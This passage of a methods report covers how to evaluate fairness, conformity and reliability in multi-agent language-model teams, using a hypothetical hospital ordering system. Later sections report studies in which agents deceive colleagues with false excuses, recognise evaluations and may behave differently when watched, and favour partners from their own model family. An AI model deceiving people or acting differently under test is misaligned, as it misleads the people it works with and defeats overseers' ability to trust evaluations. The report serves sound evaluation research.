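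The average can still hide a badly treated partner. If three partners are rated 5 and one is rated 1, the average is 4.0, the same as if all four were rated 4. Within a single exchange, perfect respect with no real explanation (5 and 1) averages the same as mediocre ratings for both (3 and 3). An evaluator should therefore report the two ratings separately for each partner.

Binkyte tested the framework in a negotiation between two GPT-4 agents. Agent A proposed how to divide ten tokens, either equally or with six or seven for itself. It wrote respectfully or dismissively and gave a clear reason or a vague one, in a setting that was either collaborative or competitive. These choices make 24 combinations, and Binkyte ran each five times, for a total of 120 runs. Agent B rated each proposal and accepted or rejected it. Adding the two settings together gives these acceptances:

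| Split | Respectful, clear | Respectful, vague | Dismissive, clear | Dismissive, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 6:4 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 7:3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The split affected B's decisions most. Among equal splits, B accepted all 20 respectful proposals and 13 of the 20 dismissive ones, which is reasonable evidence that tone also affected its decisions. The evidence that explanations mattered is much weaker, since B accepted 16 of the 20 equal splits with a clear reason and 17 of the 20 with a vague one. A clear reason seems to have helped only with the 6:4 split, and only when the tone was respectful.

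The counts for equal splits don't support Binkyte's conclusion that respect matters more in collaborative settings and explanation more in competitive ones. With a dismissive tone, A received two fewer acceptances out of ten in the collaborative setting and five fewer out of ten in the competitive one. The study's two kinds of statistical model also gave conflicting results. For the collaborative setting, a decision tree gave explanation no weight, while logistic regression gave it more weight than respect.

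The instructions are a more serious limitation. B was instructed to assess how clear the justification was and how respectful the tone was, then decide based on perceived fairness. B may have rejected polite-sounding terms in a rude message because of those instructions, and without them it might have accepted its five tokens. Some rejected proposals also appear word for word in both settings, so the 120 runs are not fully independent.

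The experiment varied how A wrote and measured how B responded, but it didn't test whether an agent is ruder to some partners than to others. To test this, an evaluator could have the agent write to partners that differ only in their label, remove the labels from the agent's messages, and have a separate rater score the messages for rudeness.

Software can measure some qualities of an explanation without using a model as a judge. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares explanations for different demographic groups by their length, emotional tone, certainty, sensitivity to the decision and sophistication of language. Measuring these separately would reveal an agent that writes at length to every partner but is dismissive towards some. The study leaves out factual correctness because checking it requires known answers or expert judgement, so a long, courteous explanation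 could score well even if it is false.

### Why a group needs its own test

The way a team combines its agents' decisions can widen or narrow a gap. Suppose the hospital's agents C and D each act on 80% of F's corrections and 60% of E's, a gap of 20 points, and decide independently of each other. If one agent is enough to restore an order, F succeeds in 96% of cases and E in 84%, so the gap narrows to 12 points. If both agents must act, F succeeds in 64% and E in 36%, so the gap widens to 28 points.

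When agents also influence one another, simple multiplication no longer works. Madigan and colleagues formed 20 teams of three different models. Twelve predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted credit risk. The researchers compared each team with its members working alone, using the gap in accuracy between men and women. These people were not conversation partners, but the results show how discussion changes a bias. Three of the income teams had these gaps, in percentage points:

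| Members | Each member alone | Team, in two forms of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first team had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller gap than any of its members, so a team's gap can't be reliably predicted from its members' average gap or from the worst member's gap. Across all comparisons between a team and one of its members, the team's accuracy gap was a median of 3% smaller for income and 8% smaller for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the team's gap was at least 38% larger for income and 45% larger for credit.

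These percentages can make the worst cases look more extreme than they are. A 9-point increase is a 900% increase if the gap started at 1 point, but only a 90% increase if it started at 10. The income test also covered only 488 people. If half were men and half women, changing five answers could move the gap by about 2 points, so chance could explain some of the differences between a team and its members.

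The choice of metric can reverse the result. In one form of discussion, the first team's accuracy gap was 13.3 points, larger than any member's. But the team was fairer than GPT-4.1 and Mistral Nemo alone in recognising high earners, with a gap of 0.3 points compared with their 13.1 and 15.1. It was less fair than both in wrongly classifying people as high earners, with a gap of 10.1 points compared with their 4.9 and 8.4.

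Wu and colleagues report that biased agents working together can produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their largest team has one agent that explains patterns in the data, one that predicts whether a student will pass and one that settles disagreements with a conventional statistical model. When the researchers told one Gemini 3 agent at a time to favour women, the three FBS values for mathematics students added up to 0.188, compared with an FBS of 0.366 when all three agents had the instruction.

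In the same test, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects for only two of five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate effects added up to 0.184, but the combined effect was 0.090. Testing agents one at a time can therefore overestimate a group's bias as well as underestimate it.

An evaluator should measure unfairness at the level where it does harm, then test single agents to find the cause. The hospital should mainly compare how often E's correct messages lead the team to restore an order with how often F's do. Identity swaps on C and D can then show which agent to fix. The hospital should also check whether the wards that depend on E run short of supplies.

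Few studies connect these levels. Yang-Smith and colleagues sorted the measures in the 18 studies they reviewed into four types: scores on bias benchmarks, gaps between groups, measures of interaction such as conformity, and discussions of principle without a defined metric. They found that studies of interaction seldom check for gaps between demographic groups, while studies of bias rarely measure interaction. The results of the two kinds of study are therefore hard to compare.

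### When metrics disagree

Suppose a hospital can choose between three versions of an ordering agent, which give useful replies to four partners at these rates:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | 0.90, 0.90, 0.84, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 |
| Average | **0.81** | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Worst-served partner | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.65** |
| Largest gap | 0.30 | **0.05** | 0.35 |
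| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.67 | **0.92** | 0.65 |
| Jain's index | 0.98 | **1.00** | 0.97 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | **0.02** | 0.09 |

Version 1 has the best average, while version 3 does most for the worst-served partner. Version 2 scores best on all four measures of equality, so the hospital would choose it if it aimed only for equality, even though every partner would get better service from either of the other versions.

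The same conflict appears in the hospital results of Chaki and colleagues. Against an opponent with no ethical instructions, an agent that followed an ethics of care produced the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.131. An agent that prioritized disadvantaged patients had a higher coefficient, 0.227, but met more of the worst-off patient's needs, 74% compared with 70%. Neither allocation is fairer on both measures, so someone has to decide whether equality or the position of the worst-off patient matters more.

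A report should therefore give the level of treatment alongside any gap. If the rates in version 1 were all halved, the largest gap would seem to improve, from 0.30 to 0.15, while the ratio, Jain's index and the Gini coefficient wouldn't change. None of the four would show that every partner now gets half as many useful replies. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* also reports the share of all requests served, so that a system that gives nobody anything can't rank best. The study of shared computing resources similarly aims to reduce the worst slowdowns while keeping the total amount of work close to that of a system built for speed.

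The right metric depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Does a partner's label change how the agent treats it? | Identity-swap difference, with both rates and the number of pairs |
| Does the agent judge all partners' messages by the same standard? | Acceptance of correct and of wrong messages, for each partner |
| Is any partner badly served? | The lowest rate, or a low percentile if there are many partners |
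| How unequal is the service overall? | Gini coefficient or Jain's index, with the average and the lowest rate |
| Is a rare harm more common for some partners? | Both rates, their difference and their ratio |
| Is the agent less polite or less clear with some partners? | Separate ratings of respect and explanation from a rater who can't see the labels |
| Does a team treat partners unequally? | The same measures, applied to the team's final actions |

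The identity-swap difference and the two acceptance rates are the most useful figures for E's ignored correction. Jain's index would add little, because there are only two partners and a single number can't show which one the hospital neglects. The hospital should choose its metrics and the largest gap it will tolerate before it sees the results. Otherwise, a supplier of any of the three versions could pick a metric that puts its own version first.

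## How far the test results can be trusted

An agent may pass on a warning in every test run only because the evaluator told it to pass on everything. Even a well-chosen metric would then measure the effect of the instruction more than the agent's own tendency to pass on warnings. Judge models, scripted partners, clues that the agent is being tested and too few runs can mislead an evaluator in similar ways.

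### Instructions that produce the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, includes reruns of five published experiments. In one, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original instructions told each agent to pass it on "as accurately as possible", and without that phrase the message lost its meaning significantly faster. In another, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and 56% of them came to believe a false news story. Without that instruction, 33% did. The researchers repeated the comparison with reworded prompts and still found a gap of 16 percentage points, so the exact wording does not explain the result.

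The audit is about whether such simulations resemble human society. A test of a working team can include an instruction to be accurate if the team also has that instruction at work, but the results may not apply to agents without it. Zeng's relay results, for example, come from agents told to pass on the complete brief.

The hospital should therefore test its agents with their real instructions, then again without any sentence that names the behaviour being tested. A third version with the opposite instruction shows how much instructions alone can change the result. The hospital should also test a few paraphrases of each version. If the behaviour appears in only one version, the evaluator should report it as an effect of that instruction.

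### Judge models that miss failures

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared judge models with people. Two experts labelled about 100 runs in which GPT-4o worked with real tools, such as a file system and a chat program, and agreed with each other 94% of the time. They found unsafe behaviour in 71.7% of the runs, while the judge model GPT-4.1 found it in only 35.9%. The judge often missed an unsafe act when the agent carried it out without first saying it would. It also took minor tool errors to mean that the agent had never reached the risky step.

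A judge that misses half of all failures in every condition halves the measured gap between conditions. Missing more failures in one condition than in another is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose an agent wrongly ignores 20% of corrections from every partner. If the judge catches 90% of these failures with one partner and 60% with another, the measured rates will be 18% and 12%.

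Yu and colleagues, who developed REPA to predict how errors spread, audited their judge on 200 pairs of outputs, with a planted error in one output of each pair. The judge scored how much worse the error made the output. They compared its scores with reference scores using Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. The coefficient was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. For example, if the reference scores for three outputs are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, a judge that gives 0, 0.2 and 0.4 has a perfect correlation with them but a concordance of only 0.62.

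The reference scores were averages of scores from two other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, not human ratings. The two models' agreement was 0.93 for factual errors and 0.75 for hallucination, so they scored hallucination less consistently. Their scores for faithfulness to the source varied more, both between the models and between two versions of the prompt. This audit cannot reveal a kind of error that all the models overlook.

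The conversation around an answer may also affect a judge's rating. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judge models rate the same answers with and without the peer messages that the answering agent had read. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when shown messages from correct peers and lower ones when the peers were wrong, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. Even without peer messages, the four open-weight judges agreed only weakly (an alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They rated known correct answers 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases, and in 97.5% when they were also given the answer key.

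The hospital often doesn't need a judge, because its database shows whether an order still stands. Vijayvargiya and colleagues recommend combining such checks with a judge, since a check of the final state misses harmful attempts that failed. When only a judge can score something, such as rudeness, the evaluator should hide the partners' labels from the judge and mix in examples of known quality. People should also score a sample from every condition, so the evaluator can see whether the judge makes more mistakes in some conditions than in others.

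### Scripted partners

A script keeps the partners' words identical in every condition, but an agent may then react to the repeated text and not to the partners. In Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, six small open models answered a question, saw six lines asserting a wrong answer, then answered again. The lines had different sources in different conditions:

| What the model saw | Right answers given up |
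|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity therefore did not depend on having a partner. Hao and colleagues asked agents to reconsider alone, which controls for changes of mind but not for this effect of repeated text. A test of conformity also needs a condition with the same text but no speaker. Only the difference from that condition measures the partners' influence.

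Live partners can produce different results from scripted ones. In one experiment in the PIMMUR audit, each agent originally received a tally of how many others chose each answer. When the researchers replaced this tally with a live discussion, agents switched answers less often, and the odds of switching differed by a factor of about 1.5. Live discussion also changed what the agents read, so the tally may not explain the whole difference. A script can also make influence look too weak, as the experimenters' scripted cheat did in one of Vaid's tests.

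An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both methods by recording messages from live runs and replaying them word for word in every condition. A smaller live test can then show whether the effect persists when partners can reply.

### One model or one scenario

Many of the experiments on conformity and privacy used models from 2024 or small open models, so their results may not hold for newer models. In Chen's tests, the newest models showed almost no favouritism on a task where many others showed a lot. Results from older models can help the hospital decide what to test, but it still needs to run the tests on the version it uses, and again after each update.

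Even with current models, testing one scenario is not enough. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested nine models in a simulated company chat. In each run, two agents represented employees who privately refused to work with a colleague, but one of them had to. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 of 20 agents said nothing deceptive about their reasons. In a second scenario, the agent could accept a movable appointment and use it as an excuse by presenting it as fixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of 10 runs. By contrast, all 20 Kimi K3 agents misled others in the first scenario, but the model used the excuse in at most 2 of 10 runs in the second. The second scenario had stricter confidentiality rules, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, an evaluator who ran only one scenario could have ranked the two models either way, depending on the scenario.

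### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use, or less carefully because nothing is at stake. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUROC scores, which measure the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues asked the question directly, so their results don't show how often models suspect a test unprompted or act on the suspicion.

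In the PIMMUR audit, six current models identified a simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. One of the rerun experiments suggests that this can affect behaviour. Agents in groups of three saw a list of who was whose friend or enemy and decided whether to change their own relationships. In 60.7% of cases, they ended up in patterns that a well-known theory predicts, such as befriending an enemy's enemy, and they often cited the theory in their reasoning. The figure fell to 34.4% when agents had varied profiles and had to work out the relationships from conversation, which also made the theory harder to recognise. Having them work out the relationships from conversation without varied profiles made almost no difference.

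The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other dangerous episodes. An obvious danger could cause both suspicion and caution, so this doesn't establish that suspicion made the model safer. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then followed the instruction anyway. Taraz and colleagues found that awareness of being tested did not suppress deception. Still, an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

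Evaluators can remove some of the clues that reveal a test. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents running a simulated habitat noticed placeholder names and sensor clocks that started at zero. After the researchers corrected these and other details, no agent wrote in its reports that it was in a simulation in any of 672 runs. An agent may still suspect a test without writing it down. Evaluators can also compare their tests with real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute compares its tests with records of its staff using Claude Code. The institute warns that models may recognise some high-stakes tasks as tests because they rarely do such work.

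A realistic test for the hospital would replay a day of ordinary messages, with the patients' details changed, and insert the test message among them. The evaluator should then ask a separate copy of the model whether the transcript looks like a test, and compare its answers between conditions. If agent E's label makes a run look like a test of bias, agent C may treat E more fairly in that run than in normal use.

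### How many runs a test needs

The required number of runs depends mostly on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. In the conformity experiments, models followed a wrong majority from their own group and from another in 16.7% and 7.6% of trials when they answered immediately, and in 8.1% and 5.6% when they reasoned first. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (80% power). The number of independent trials per condition is then about

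*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the 5% and 80% standards. For the first pair of rates, *n* = 7.85 × 0.2093/0.091², or about 200. For the second, *n* = 7.85 × 0.1273/0.025², or about 1,600. A test with 200 trials per condition would probably miss the smaller gap, so a non-significant result would not show that reasoning had removed the bias.

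Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If the evaluator sends each message under both labels and the agent's response differs in only 12% of the pairs, about 106 pairs (212 runs) would be enough to detect the larger gap, compared with 400 unpaired runs.

The formula assumes that each trial adds new information. Soffer and colleagues used temperature 0, a setting at which a model always chooses its most likely next token. Repeating a question at that setting gives nearly the same answer each time, so only new questions add information. At higher settings, repeated runs show how much an agent varies, but ten runs of one question still tend to resemble one another. The number of runs divided by

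1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

gives the number of independent trials they are worth, where *m* is the number of runs per question and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 questions, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 runs are worth 200/3.7, or about 54 independent trials.

The same applies to agents in one conversation. Taraz and colleagues note that the two agents in each of their runs are "not independent samples", so 140 agents give only 70 independent conversations. If C and D both ignore E because each has confirmed the other's mistake, the hospital has observed one team failure, not two. The simplest solution is to count one outcome per conversation. Another is to use a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that accounts for similarities between results from the same conversation or question. Hu and Qu used one for their main comparison because their trials shared the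 same questions and first answers.

Each added measurement improves precision less than the one before. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of measurements per agent from 5 to 100, the range of their estimates shrank to between 19% and 24% of its original width. With 150 measurements, it was still between 16% and 19%. This fits the usual rule that halving the uncertainty takes four times as many measurements.

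An evaluator who makes many comparisons will probably find some differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Soffer and colleagues tested six label effects, two for each kind of label. Four had a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) below 0.05. Three of those are also below the corrected threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The fourth, greater conformity to the model's own colour group, is above it, with a *p*-value of 0.036.

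Averages can also hide differences between models. Across all 12 models, the extra conformity to a model's own family was not significant (*p* = 0.086). Without Llama-3.2-3B, the main exception, the *p*-value was 0.0017. Leaving out a model after seeing the results can make a weak effect look strong, so the average across all the models should remain the main result. Also showing each model's result lets readers see whether one model accounts for the overall finding. If the evaluator wants to know whether an effect holds for models in general, asking more questions cannot fully make up for testing only a few models.

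### A combined test for the hospital team

The hospital can test for misreading, shared errors and unequal treatment in the same runs. As in the test of "hold", ward 3 wants its order kept in reserve in half of the runs and has withdrawn it in the other half. Agent A tells agent B what the ward wants, in either clear or ambiguous words, and B acts. A partner then sends the team a correct or incorrect follow-up message about the ward's request. The message carries the label of the hospital's own model family, the label of another company's model or no label. The partner's permissions and track record stay the same. The team can check the message by looking up the request.

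Two kinds of wording, two kinds of content and three labels make 12 conditions. The software assigns the label at random after B has acted, so the label cannot affect B's first reading. The order's final state in the database shows whether the team handled the order correctly.

Suppose each condition has 200 runs, and B misreads 10 of 200 clear messages and 120 of 200 ambiguous ones. After a correct follow-up, the team repairs 90% of the misreadings if the label shows its own family and 50% if it shows the other company. After a wrong follow-up, the team spoils 40% of the orders that B had right if the label shows its own family and 10% if it shows the other company. The numbers of wrong orders would be:

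| A's wording | Follow-up message | Own family's label | Other company's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct | 1 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Ambiguous | Correct | 12 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Clear | Wrong | 86 of 200 | 29 of 200 |
| Ambiguous | Wrong | 152 of 200 | 128 of 200 |

When the wording is ambiguous and the correction is labelled as coming from the other company, 30% of orders end up wrong, because the team leaves misreadings in place that it would have repaired for its own family. Simpler tests would miss this main problem. In tests with only clear wording and correct follow-ups, the error rates for the two labels differ by just 2 percentage points. In tests with only own-family partners and correct follow-ups, ambiguous wording adds just 5.5 points. Averaging over all the conditions would also hide the problem, because the team ignores more of the other company's wrong messages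 too. Overall, 251 of 800 orders are wrong with own-family labels, compared with 222 with the other company's.

After correct follow-ups, the gap between the labels is 24 points with ambiguous wording and 2 points with clear wording. The 22-point difference between these gaps, called an interaction, arises because ambiguity produced more misreadings to repair. It does not mean that ambiguity made the team more biased, since the team repaired 90% of misreadings under one label and 50% under the other with either wording. The evaluator has to compare these repair rates to find out whether ambiguity also affects the bias, but ten misreadings per condition are too few. To collect more, the evaluator could start extra runs after B has misread the message, with either wording in the conversation.

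The evaluator can include shared errors by varying when the correction arrives. In some runs it comes before C and D record B's mistake, and in others it comes after each has cited the other as confirmation. Suppose early corrections succeed 90% of the time when they come from the team's own family and 50% when they come from the other company, while late ones succeed 85% and 20% of the time. The gap grows from 40 to 65 points, so C and D's false confirmation makes the unequal treatment worse, which testing B alone would not show.

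About 50 runs in each of the four conditions that combine correct follow-ups with one of the two labels would be enough to detect an interaction of 22 points. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take roughly 900 runs per condition at similar rates. The hospital should therefore choose its main comparison in advance and set the number of runs accordingly. The 12 basic conditions, with 200 runs each, already require 2,400 team runs per model. A pilot with 20 runs per condition would show whether the test can work at all, because if B never misreads "hold", neither kind of partner has a misreading to correct.
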